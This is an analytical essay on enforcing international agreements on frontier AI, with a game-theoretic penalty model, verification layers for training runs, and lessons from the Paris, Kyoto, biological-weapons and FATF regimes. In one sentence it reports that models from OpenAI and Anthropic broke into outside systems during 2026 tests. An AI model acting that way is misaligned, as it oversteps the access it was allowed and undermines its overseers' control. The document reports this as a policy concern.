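The International Health Regulations gave states time to become able to comply. The 2005 version required every party to develop core capacities for detecting, assessing and reporting disease outbreaks. These depend on laboratories, trained staff and working communication from remote districts to the capital, which a government cannot create just by signing. The Regulations took effect in 2007 and gave parties five years. A party could get two more years by justifying the need and presenting a plan, and another two in exceptional circumstances with a new plan. The last possible deadline was therefore in 2016, nine years after the Regulations took effect.

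Many governments needed the extra time, though some may have needed it because they chose to spend little on laboratories. But penalties in 2012 would have hit governments that were building slowly as well as those that were hardly trying.

Nine years is too long for rules on frontier AI, because what the most capable systems can do may change within a year. An agreement that waited for every party to build a full regulator would leave its main risks uncovered. It could instead require the simplest duties immediately, such as naming a contact office, and give states more time for duties that require specialists.

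### A state with frontier developers and a state with few regulators

If the United States or China broke a cap on training, it could hardly claim that it was unable to comply. Each has only a few companies capable of frontier training, and these rely on large, expensive data centres. The American government already expects chip sellers to find out whom data centres in other countries serve, so it could surely learn what its own largest developers are doing. If one of them exceeded the cap at a known site and the government did nothing, the natural explanation would be the enforcement school's, that the government chose not to comply.

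Unclear rules could still cause honest disputes between the two governments. One might count several smaller training runs as a single run, while the other counts them separately. Precise definitions could prevent some of these disputes, but not all, because developers will change their methods.

Some duties may also be impossible for any state to fulfil. If a treaty required governments to guarantee that no model would break into outside systems during tests, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, even a government with excellent regulators could fail. But it could always refuse to let a developer build the system. A duty not to train certain models is therefore easier to enforce fairly than a duty to make them safe, because a state can comply without a technical breakthrough.

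A government's willingness to comply may change even when its capacity does not. Warren and co-authors, who also studied Article VIII, found that partisan shifts in a government, whether to the left or the right, affected its compliance. An American or Chinese promise might similarly depend on who is in office. Good compliance with the two countries' incident channel would be weak evidence that they could keep a cap without penalties, because the channel is close to the shallow row of the table and the cap is close to the deep one.

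By contrast, a state with a handful of regulators and no large data centres has nothing to gain from cheating on a training cap that none of its companies could reach. It is more likely to miss a yearly report, leave a contact office empty at night or take years to pass a law. The management school's advice fits such a state well, because tariffs or a ban on chip sales would not produce the missing specialists, and no rival would gain a lead from the lapse.

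A host state may be both unable and unwilling to comply. It could have too few engineers to check what a foreign company runs in its data centres, and want the company's investment too much to ask. Outside pressure may already have made Malaysia more willing to demand disclosures from its data centres, but it would not enable Malaysian officials to check whether they are true.

### How an outsider could tell the difference

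The nature of the duty sometimes shows whether a state was unwilling or unable to comply. A government needs no special skill to refrain from running or funding a prohibited project. It can more plausibly claim that it failed to notice a private company's project, but that claim becomes weaker as the project gets larger, because a site that draws as much power as a city is hard to overlook.

In less obvious cases, an observer can look at what the same government manages to do in other areas. Simmons and Hopkins used related economic policies as signs of political will, and the same method works for AI. Suppose a government says it can't find out how many chips its largest data centre holds, but its customs office has approved a tax exemption for every shipment. The information exists, so the problem must be poor coordination or a lack of interest. Outsiders could test which it is by telling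 the regulator where to look.

The pattern of failures also helps show whether a state is unwilling or unable to comply. An understaffed office tends to be late with everything, so a shortage of staff is a poor explanation when a government promptly reports incidents at foreign companies but never at its own leading developer.

Secrecy should count against a government, but not conclusively, since officials may hide incompetence as well as cheating. The Soviet Union claimed that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, but outsiders could see its location and the direction it faced, and both contradicted the claim. But from outside a data centre, training a banned model may look much like serving ordinary customers. Observers would need chip records, power data or access to the site to test a similar excuse.

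When there is time, offering help is probably the best way to test whether a government cannot comply or will not. Other parties could pay for training and inspectors, and grant an extension only if the government explains what it lacks and publishes dated steps, much as the health rules require a plan. Governments that want to comply have good reason to accept, so a government's claim that it cannot comply becomes harder to believe if it refuses every form of help and still does nothing.

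A government's response to an offer of help can be misleading, however. A government that intends to comply may still refuse foreign inspectors because it fears spying, so the offer should include money or training that gives outsiders no access to sensitive sites. Another may accept the money with no intention of complying and miss every deadline. Keeping extensions short would limit what it could gain this way, and the parties could tie each extension to a step they can check, such as passing a law or hiring a set number of inspectors.

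The hardest case is a government that chooses not to build the capacity to comply. It could attract data centres with cheap land and tax breaks while giving their regulator four employees and no right to enter the buildings, so that the regulator really could not do its job. The other parties could compare what the government spends on promoting the industry with what it spends on supervising it. They could also ask it to give the regulator legal powers first, since those cost little. A poor country might still have good reasons to spend its money on hospitals rather than supervision.

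These signs will often conflict, so the agreement needs a default presumption for each kind of duty. If a small state misses a report, the parties could presume it could not comply and offer help, because a mistake would do little harm. If a training run exceeds the cap in a state with frontier developers, the parties could presume a deliberate breach and ask the government to show otherwise within days, because a rival could gain a lead while they waited for proof.

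## How large and how certain must a penalty be, and when does it keep states out?

A penalty has to be large enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, but governments that intend to comply must still be willing to sign. These aims conflict because any system of penalties will also penalize some honest governments, either after a false alarm or because they lacked the staff to do what they promised. A small model shows how large a penalty has to be for different kinds of state, and when it keeps them from signing.

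### The two conditions

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | Value of membership, such as other states' restraint or access to chips |
| c | Cost of complying |
| G | Extra gain from cheating |
| S | Size of the penalty |
| p | Chance that a cheat pays the penalty |
| r | Chance that a state trying to comply pays it anyway |
| N | Cost that members impose on a state that stays out |

A member that tries to comply can expect V − c − rS. A member that cheats saves the cost of complying and can expect V + G − pS. An outsider gets −N, or zero if the members leave it alone. So a member does better by complying if

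(p − r)S ≥ G + c

and an honest state does better by joining than by staying out if

V − c − rS ≥ −N.

In the first condition, deterrence depends on the gap between p and r. If honest members were penalized as often as cheats, even an enormous penalty would give nobody a reason to comply. A high r therefore weakens deterrence, and it also makes joining less attractive. N appears only in the second condition, so threatening outsiders can get states to join but doesn't make them comply once they are members.

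### A capable state and a state with few regulators

All the numbers below are invented. The capable state, which could be one with frontier developers, would gain a lot by cheating and can easily carry out its duties. The low-capacity state would gain little by cheating, but compliance costs it more and it often fails when it tries to comply. The last two columns assume that outsiders pay nothing.

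| State | V | c | G | p | r | Smallest S that deters | Largest S at which it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 21.8 | 160 |
| Low-capacity | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 25 | 15 |
| Low-capacity, with help | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 80 |

Suppose negotiators set the penalty at 22 to deter the capable state. The left side of the first condition is then 0.55 × 22 = 12.1, just above the 12 that this state would gain by cheating. The state still joins, with an expected payoff of 6.9, because it is rarely penalized by mistake.

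The same penalty fails for the low-capacity state. The deterrent is 0.2 × 22 = 4.4, less than the 5 the state saves by not complying. Its expected payoff from honest membership is −2.8, so it stays out. No other penalty would work either. Below 15 the state joins but doesn't comply, and above 25 it would comply as a member but won't join.

The state with less to gain from cheating is harder to deter. Cheating here mostly means signing and then not hiring inspectors, and the state has little reason to hire them because doing so only lowers its chance of being penalized from 60% to 40%.

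Help that lowers c to 2 and r to 0.1 reverses both results. At a penalty of 22, the deterrent rises to 11, which exceeds the saving of 3, and the state joins with a payoff of 5.8. Most of the change comes from the lower r. If help lowered only the cost of complying, the state would comply if it joined, but its payoff would be −0.8, so it would still stay out. If help lowered only r, leaving the cost at 4, the state would join with a payoff of 3.8 and comply.

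The parties may therefore achieve more by making sure that a regulator's honest mistakes don't trigger a penalty than by paying its salaries. Some of the reduction in r could come from procedure alone, such as reviewing whether a state was able to comply before punishing it.

But the same leniency can't safely apply to every state. Suppose a forgiving review cut the capable state's r to zero but also cut its p from 0.6 to 0.5, because that state is good at making excuses. A penalty of 22 would then produce a deterrent of 11, less than the 12 needed, so the capable state would cheat.

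### If only reputation is at stake

Under diplomatic minimum commitments, a government that breaches the agreement loses only goodwill. If S is 6, the capable state now faces a deterrent of 3.3 against a gain of 12. It joins readily because it can expect 16.4 if it cheats, compared with 7.7 if it complies.

The low-capacity state also joins and fails to comply, since it expects a payoff of 7.4 if it does nothing and 3.6 if it tries to comply. With help, the deterrent and the saving from not complying are both exactly 3, so reputation is just enough to make it comply.

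The floor attracts every state in the example, and with help it can also secure compliance from the weakest. It can't enforce a demanding duty on a capable state, but it could enforce a lighter one. A reputational cost of 6 is enough for any duty where the cost of complying and the gain from cheating add up to no more than 3.3. A duty to report incidents might meet that limit, but a cap on training almost certainly wouldn't. Downs and his co-authors found the same pattern in tariff agreements.

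### What decides the chance of paying

The required penalty rises quickly as p falls. Deterring the capable state takes a penalty of 22 when p is 0.6, 48 when p is 0.3, and 120 when p is 0.15. Once p drops below 0.125, any penalty large enough to deter the state also keeps it out of the agreement, because the penalty it has a small risk of receiving by mistake is now so large.

A state that breaks the agreement faces a penalty only if somebody detects the breach, other governments believe the evidence, and they then act on it. If the chance of a convincing finding is 80% and the chance of a response to it is 75%, the probability of a penalty, p, is 0.6.

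*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides detection into two tasks: checking that declared data centres are doing what the state claims, and making sure that there are no undeclared uses, either in hidden facilities or in unexplained hours at known ones. A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worse, so excellent monitoring of declared sites won't raise p much if hiding a site is easy.

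Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could cover both tasks. The first uses security features inside AI chips, the second taps the data that passes between chips, and the third uses sensors that measure things like power consumption. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they still have unsolved security problems. Until research makes real progress, a determined state could probably get around all three technical layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

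*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a similarly cautious assessment of the technology but a more hopeful one of access. Most of the methods it reviews need years of development. Chips that can reliably report their location even when a well-funded government tries to defeat them are at least two years away. But inspectors could count chips and install cameras today if governments let them in. New chips are easier to track than the millions already in use, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. In the near term, p therefore depends at least as much on the access governments grant as on what engineers can build.

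Inspectors may learn secrets, and a state will count that risk as part of c, its cost of complying. Inspections can still be worthwhile. If they raised the capable state's p from 0.3 to 0.6 but doubled its c to 4, the penalty needed to deter it would fall from 48 to about 25.

### Several weak checks and the problem of false alarms

Even if each of the six layers had only a 15% chance of catching a given violation, at least one would catch it 62% of the time, provided they worked independently. That is about the value of p in the example.

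But false alarms add up in the same way. If each layer wrongly accused an honest state 1% of the time, the combined rate would be about 6%, which is tolerable. At 5% per layer, the combined rate would be 26%, and the capable state would start to resemble the low-capacity one.

The parties could require two layers to agree before imposing a penalty. With 15% detection and 1% false alarms per layer, p would fall to 22% and r to about 0.15%. The penalty needed to deter the capable state would rise from about 21 to 54, but honest states would hardly ever face it. These figures are probably too optimistic, because real layers are unlikely to be fully independent. A government that can silence a whistleblower can probably also coach the staff who give interviews. Even so, a heavy penalty that needs corroboration looks better than a lighter one that any single alarm can trigger, provided that governments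 would actually impose the heavy one.

Baker and colleagues point out that the parties could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a breach. Either rule would keep a capable state from avoiding a penalty simply by refusing. But it could also raise r for a low-capacity state, because an office that has lost its records and one that is hiding them both fail to hand them over.

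### Detection has to come in time

Detecting a violation is useful only if the other parties still have time to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats an agreement's stability as depending on how much defecting first improves a state's chance of winning the race. If checks run almost in real time, a defector would have to gain a decisive advantage within hours. Fast detection therefore lowers G as well as raising p.

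*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works this out for two rivals that pause frontier development. If one side catches the other cheating in time, the penalty is that the pause ends and both go back to racing. In the main example, a country scores 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other doesn't respond, and 1 in a race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it works, while being caught lowers the score from 3.2 to 1, a loss of 2.2. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. The game assumes that every finding of cheating is true, so r is zero.

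The time available to detect violations shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding computing power even though their models don't advance. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need less than six. Inspectors have to find violations faster to keep the same odds of catching them in time, which makes monitoring more expensive. In the example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to either country. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

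Closer rivals need less time to catch up. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the 19 months is not a forecast. The direction of the effect is more convincing. A treaty that fixed its inspection schedule at the start would gradually deter less, even if inspectors did their work perfectly.

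### Penalties that governments would rather not impose

No court or police force enforces treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treated this as the defining feature of international environmental agreements and asked what they can achieve if every member has to find it worthwhile to stay. In both of his models, they achieve very little when many countries share the problem.

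Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, uses a simple example of ten identical countries that each suffer a tenth of the damage from any country's emissions. A country acting alone counts only the damage at home, so it sets its carbon price at a tenth of the level best for the world. Two countries that agree to count each other's damage will double their price, and both gain. But as a group grows, its members must cut emissions more, and each could save more by leaving while the others keep cutting. Only groups of two or three are stable. The ten countries end up as five pairs, with a carbon price at a fifth of the best level.

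Frontier AI has an advantage here because the leading developers are in two countries, and a stable agreement between those two could cover most of the present danger. The advantage lasts only until a third country catches up.

Barrett (2008) later argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty has to attract participants, get them to comply, and demand a substantial change in behaviour, all at the same time. Fixing one of these tends to move the free-riding to another. If negotiators add penalties, for instance, governments may water down the obligations so that they are never penalised. In the model, they would bargain the obligations down until G + c was so small that S hardly mattered.

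Barrett also thinks that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. If so, p depends on S, although the model treats them as separate. If doubling the penalty from 22 to 44 halved the chance that governments would impose it, on cheats and honest states alike, the gap between p and r would also halve and the deterrent would not change. If the chance fell by more than half, the harsher penalty would deter less than the milder one.

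States are often reluctant to impose a penalty because it would hurt them too. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change let its parties suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits. Suspending a large seller would have raised permit prices for buyers in countries that had kept the rules, so those countries had good reason to object. Cutting off chip sales to a violator poses the same problem, since the supplier loses a customer.

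The penalty can also be so dangerous that a government prefers to leave the cheating unanswered. Gan's main example uses fairly mild risks. With the much higher risks in the scenario behind the model, where a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than restart the race. Its threat to do so isn't believable for about the first six months, until safety research has made a race less deadly, so even perfect detection wouldn't deter cheating during that time.

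Barrett notes that trade penalties on outsiders also have to cover members that break the rules. Otherwise a country could join to escape the penalty and then ignore its obligations. The worked example has the reverse problem, since it penalises members but not outsiders. A penalty of 22 is meant to deter the capable state, but membership is worth only 10 to that state, so it can quit when it gets caught and lose only 10. For the penalty of 22 to hold, the agreement would also have to penalise outsiders by about 12.

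### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* also contains the best-known attempt to calculate what outsiders should pay. Club members would keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus chose not to base the tariff on how much carbon went into each product, because that would be complicated to calculate and would put little pressure on countries to join, since most emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border. The proposed ban on imports made with uncertified AI would also be complicated to apply, because states would have to work out which products were made with it.

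The model divides the world into 15 regions and tests 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. With a minimum price of $12.50 or $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, every region joined when the tariff was 2% or more. At $50, a tariff of 5% achieved over 90% of the possible gains.

With a target carbon price of $100, the club mostly failed. Even a 10% tariff didn't bring in every region. With medium tariffs, the global average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target, because most regions chose to pay the tariff rather than join.

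The reason for the failure applies well beyond climate policy. A higher carbon price makes membership more expensive but doesn't increase the harm from the tariff. In the terms used above, c grows with the ambition of the agreement, while N stays the same. For the same reason, market access is a better lever for securing testing than for securing a long halt.

In one of Nordhaus's examples, the minimum price is $25, all the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. With no tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. Of that $52.3 billion change, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding other countries' tariffs and $36.7 billion from the tariffs the United States could charge the remaining outsiders.

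So in this example, about 70% of the incentive is the benefit of taxing others. The calculation relies on a standard result in trade theory, that a large economy can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers bear part of it. AI penalties would rarely bring such a gain, because a country that shuts out the best models or refuses to sell chips loses something itself. Members would therefore have less reason to join or to carry out the threat.

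Participation also varied by region. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% and the EU in 83%, compared with 63% for China, 53% for India and 45% for South Africa. Regions with carbon-intensive economies, where compliance would be expensive, were more likely to stay out. By the same logic, countries with large AI developers would be the hardest to bring into a cap on training.

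Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until their income per person passed some threshold. The invented low-capacity state shows why this is sensible. With a penalty of 22 and a charge of 3 on outsiders, it would join, because honest membership would leave it only 2.8 worse off. It still wouldn't comply, because joining and doing nothing would leave it 2.2 worse off. With a penalty of 25 and a charge of 4, it would join and comply, but it would be 4 worse off than if the agreement had never existed. Getting such a state to sign can take much less pressure on outsiders than getting it to set up a working regulator.

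The results apply only loosely to AI. In the model, each additional ton of carbon does the same damage, and Nordhaus warns that a catastrophic threshold would raise different problems. The most serious AI risks may resemble such a threshold, with one dangerous system doing most of the harm. If so, a club that included nearly every state could still fail because of one that stayed out.

### Developers and the value of being inside

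A company deciding whether to submit to an international scheme faces the same two conditions. V might be access to customers in the member countries, and S a fine or the loss of a licence. The same nominal penalty should be more certain for a company than for a state, because a government willing to enforce its law can collect a fine through its courts, and the company can't respond with tariffs.

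Hiding violations also costs companies money. If concealing a training run cost a developer 3, its gain from cheating would drop from 10 to 7, and with the capable state's other numbers unchanged, the necessary penalty would fall from about 22 to 16. Rules that make concealment expensive can therefore replace part of the penalty, even when they don't catch anyone.

For both companies and states, the value of membership probably depends on who else is in. Suppose this value, V, rises in proportion to the share of frontier computing power that the agreement covers, up to 10 at full coverage. At a penalty of 22, the capable state joins only if V is at least 3.1, so the agreement must already cover 31% of that computing power. The low-capacity state needs 42% coverage if it gets help, and without help it wouldn't join at any level. An agreement could therefore fail to start even though everyone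 would want to belong to the finished version. Charging outsiders could bring in some of the first members, but a few members with small markets can't charge very much.

### What the model leaves out

Retaliation is the largest omission. Nordhaus assumes that countries would first amend trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. Barrett is more worried that other governments would see blunt trade penalties as illegitimate and start a trade war. China's threat of countermeasures against the American chip rule in November suggests that AI sanctions would meet the same response. If the target can retaliate, some members will stop enforcing the penalty, which lowers p.

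The model also treats each choice as final. In practice, governments deal with each other repeatedly, and punishing one violator may deter the next. That gives a state a reason to impose a sanction that wouldn't be worthwhile on its own. But repeated sanctions lose force as targets build their own supply chains.

Governments may not weigh the odds so carefully, either. A leader who badly overestimates the chance of hiding a project will cheat despite a penalty that should have been sufficient. For most duties, the parties could tolerate an occasional mistake of this kind. But in Gan's example, monitoring just good enough to deter a secret advance would still miss 68% of any that a country attempted, and in the invented case a p of 0.6 leaves four in ten cheats unpunished. If a single secret training run could do irreparable harm, the parties would need a much better chance of finding it in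 time than deterrence alone requires, and a heavier penalty wouldn't make up for weaker detection.

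## What is the record of earlier treaties with and without penalties?

Five international regimes provide some evidence of how governments behave with and without penalties. The Paris Agreement on climate change and the Biological Weapons Convention have no agreed penalties. The Kyoto Protocol, the Financial Action Task Force and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do have penalties, although the Task Force isn't a treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on the UN Security Council to impose them.

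### The Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement obliges every party to submit a national climate pledge every five years, and each pledge should go further than the one before. Each government decides what to pledge and must adopt measures aimed at meeting it, but it doesn't breach the treaty if its emissions exceed the pledge.

Parties to the Paris Agreement report on their emissions and progress every two years, and outside experts review the reports. Researchers can also estimate a country's emissions from fuel statistics, so no government could hide a large increase for long. If a party fails to submit a pledge or a report, a committee can ask why and offer advice, but Article 15 requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

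The Paris Agreement's terms attracted nearly every state, but they do little to keep states in or make them meet deadlines. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, but fewer than a third of the parties had submitted one by the end of September, according to NewClimate Institute's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). About two-thirds of countries had done so a year later.

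The results so far fall well short of the treaty's aims. According to the October 2026 summary from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), global emissions in 2035 would be 11–15% below their 2025 level if every country kept its latest pledge. But the lowest path that still returns warming to 1.5°C by 2100 requires a 45% cut. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

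Compliance with the pledges is a poor guide to what they achieve. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye are the only G20 members likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). India would do so while its emissions rise, because it promised to reduce emissions relative to the size of its economy. Downs and his co-authors would expect this when governments write their own obligations.

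The gap between what countries pledge and what their policies would deliver narrowed in 2026, mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States withdrew. Reported compliance with an AI agreement could likewise improve because its worst performer left.

The strongest evidence for the Paris Agreement is the long-term fall in projected warming. When governments adopted the treaty, the world was heading for 3–3.5°C of warming this century. UNEP now expects 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* reported that in 2025 UNEP credited the treaty with a "pivotal" role in lowering the projections. But solar power capacity also grew seven times faster than UNEP's 2015 scenarios had assumed, and much of that growth might have happened without the treaty. UNEP's review of more than 220 policy evaluations found that carbon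 taxes and emissions trading cut emissions by 5–13%. This is evidence that national policies work, but we can't tell from it how many governments adopted them because of the treaty.

The outlook can also get worse quickly. In 2025, UNEP expected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries kept their pledges. A co-author quoted in Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* said the increase to 2.6°C came from the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions.

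Developing countries have more flexibility in their reports and can make part of a pledge conditional on foreign money. But they cannot enforce rich countries' promises to them. Rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and reached that figure two years late.

Frontier AI would be easier to govern by treaty than climate change in one respect, because two countries have most of the leading developers, whereas even the G20 (without the African Union) accounts for only 76% of emissions. It would be harder in two others. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions without its help, but they can't learn much about an unreleased model that way. The Paris Agreement's five-year pledge cycle also suits a problem that builds up over decades, but several generations of AI models could appear between two pledges.

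### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, imposes a much stricter duty. Parties must never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether work is allowed therefore depends largely on its purpose, since a laboratory could grow anthrax to test a vaccine or to fill a bomb.

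The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In the 1980s the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but in most years since, fewer than half have done so. Negotiators later spent six years on an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

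Almost 190 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union, one of the first to join and one of the three governments that kept the treaty documents, violated it on an enormous scale. Around the time the Convention took effect, the Soviet government was building up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

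A penalty in the Convention's text would probably have achieved little, though the case is often used to argue for penalties. For more than a decade, the Soviet Union would have faced almost no risk of incurring it. Even after Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments complained mostly in private, because they didn't want to undermine a Soviet leader who was ending the Cold War. The Convention needed inspectors first, and then governments willing to act on what they found.

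Inspections might also have reassured the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who defected in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly making biological weapons too. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, before the Convention existed, which makes the United States a clear example of the selection effect.

The Convention has probably strengthened the taboo against biological weapons, and no government now openly claims a right to have them. But these weapons are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their users, so many governments might have avoided them without a treaty. Advanced AI, by contrast, has obvious military and commercial attractions.

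The Biological Weapons Convention requires little of poorer states beyond passing a law and securing their laboratories, though many have been slow to do even that. In return, Article X promises them access to equipment and knowledge for peaceful biology. Developing countries have long complained that exporters' controls on sensitive equipment undermine this promise.

The Biological Weapons Convention is most like an AI ban in how hard some violations can be to detect. Work on better training algorithms, or on a cluster small enough to fit in an ordinary building, would be about as hard to identify as a weapons laboratory inside a vaccine institute. Large frontier training runs are easier to find because of the chips and electricity they need. Far fewer states could attempt one than could start a biological weapons programme, for which many countries have enough microbiologists. The Soviet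 programme took years to grow, so there was still time to respond when it was exposed late. If a violation of an AI agreement were detected equally late, the agreement would probably have failed already.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had penalties for missed climate targets. It required 37 industrialised countries and the European Community to cut their emissions to an average of 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. Each had its own target, and developing countries had none, so the rules were never uniform in the sense used here. Governments reported their emissions each year, and teams of experts checked the reports.

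A country that exceeded its allowance had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%. If it had an allowance of 500 million tonnes and emitted 550 million, it would lose 65 million tonnes from its next allowance. It also had to produce a plan for returning to compliance and could no longer sell emission permits.

The deduction was a weak penalty because governments could avoid or postpone it. A government that expected a deduction could ask for a larger allowance in the next round of negotiations or refuse to take on another target. If it accepted the deduction and then missed the next target, the only penalty was a further deduction. The Protocol also required a formal amendment to make penalties binding, and the parties never adopted one.

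Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the government gave a year's notice of withdrawal, which took effect just before the first commitment period ended. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said staying in would have meant spending about C$14 billion on permits from other countries. Canada faced some criticism for leaving but no other consequences. The Protocol imposed no charge on countries outside it, so a government could escape its penalty by quitting, as in the model.

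The penalty alone does not explain Canada's withdrawal. The deduction would have applied in the second period, and the government had already announced that it would not accept a target for that period. By leaving, Canada mainly avoided being in open breach of a treaty. Japan and Russia stayed in the Protocol but also refused second-period targets, so a penalty would have had no effect on them either.

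The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol. Five months before negotiators finished the text, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would bind rich countries without also binding developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Senators were much more concerned about costs and Chinese competition than about penalties.

The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement worked in some less famous cases. In April 2008, its compliance committee suspended Greece from emissions trading because the Greek system for calculating emissions didn't meet the rules. Greece repaired the system and was trading again by November. Bulgaria went through a similar process in 2010 and 2011. Suspension gave both governments a reason to act quickly. They already meant to comply, the fault was easy to demonstrate, and they could fix it in less than a year.

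The countries that stayed in generally met their targets, some by buying permits. But the economic collapse after 1990 had already cut emissions in Russia, Ukraine and much of eastern Europe, which left them with spare allowances to sell. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair. Growth slowed after governments switched to an agreement without penalties, but China's industrial boom and the later fall in the price of solar power probably explain more of the difference than either treaty does.

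Under the Kyoto Protocol, developing countries had no emissions targets, so they couldn't incur a penalty. They could earn money by hosting projects that reduced emissions, although China and India hosted most of these. The exemption protected the weakest states, but it also covered China, which was becoming the largest emitter. An AI agreement that exempted every developing country could have the same flaw.

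The number of states with binding targets was manageable, though much larger than the number with frontier developers. The accounts worked because emissions were fairly visible. The process would be far too slow for AI, since parties had until November 2015 to settle their accounts for a period that began in 2008. A penalty seven years after a dangerous training run would have no value as a safety measure and little as a deterrent.

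### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the most successful of the five at imposing damaging penalties. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism. Its standards include rules on how banks check their customers and how governments investigate suspicious payments. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to these standards through the FATF or its regional partners, although they aren't a treaty.

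*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) detects failures. About five experts from other countries study the laws and records of the country under review, usually spend ten working days there, and then write a report. At least 27 weeks pass between the visit and the meeting at which FATF members discuss the report. The members, not the experts, decide the final wording. The round of evaluations that began in late 2025 focuses more on whether a country's laws work in practice.

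FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix the problems, and the blacklist is for those that have made too little progress and aren't cooperating. FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against some blacklisted countries. Grey-listing carries no formal restriction, but it still hurts countries because banks act on it. Many banks use software that rates each country's risk, and a new list automatically triggers more checks, lower limits or the end of a relationship with a local bank.

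In an International Monetary Fund paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated the damage from grey-listing in 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. They used a statistical method that selects the relevant influences from a long list, including interest rates, growth and exchange rates. On average, grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP. Foreign direct investment, which includes building factories and buying companies, fell by 3% of GDP.

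Lagarda and Verastegui found a much smaller effect, a fall in banking and capital inflows of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. Their data cover 86 countries, 45 of which went on the grey list during the period. To separate the effect of the listing from that of what banks had already learned during the evaluation, they also looked for a sudden change at publication and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. Some earlier studies had found little or no effect. Grey-listing therefore probably does real harm, but 7.6% looks like a high estimate.

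A penalty can hurt without achieving its purpose, and Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results do not show that grey-listing reduces money laundering. Some of the money may move to informal transfer systems or cryptocurrencies, where governments see less of it. Listed countries do pass new laws to get off the list, but other researchers whom Lagarda and Verastegui cite argue that developing economies can get trapped in cycles of superficial compliance, in which governments produce the paperwork that evaluators want and change little else. If an AI body listed countries without working regulators, many of them might likewise set up regulators that employ no engineers.

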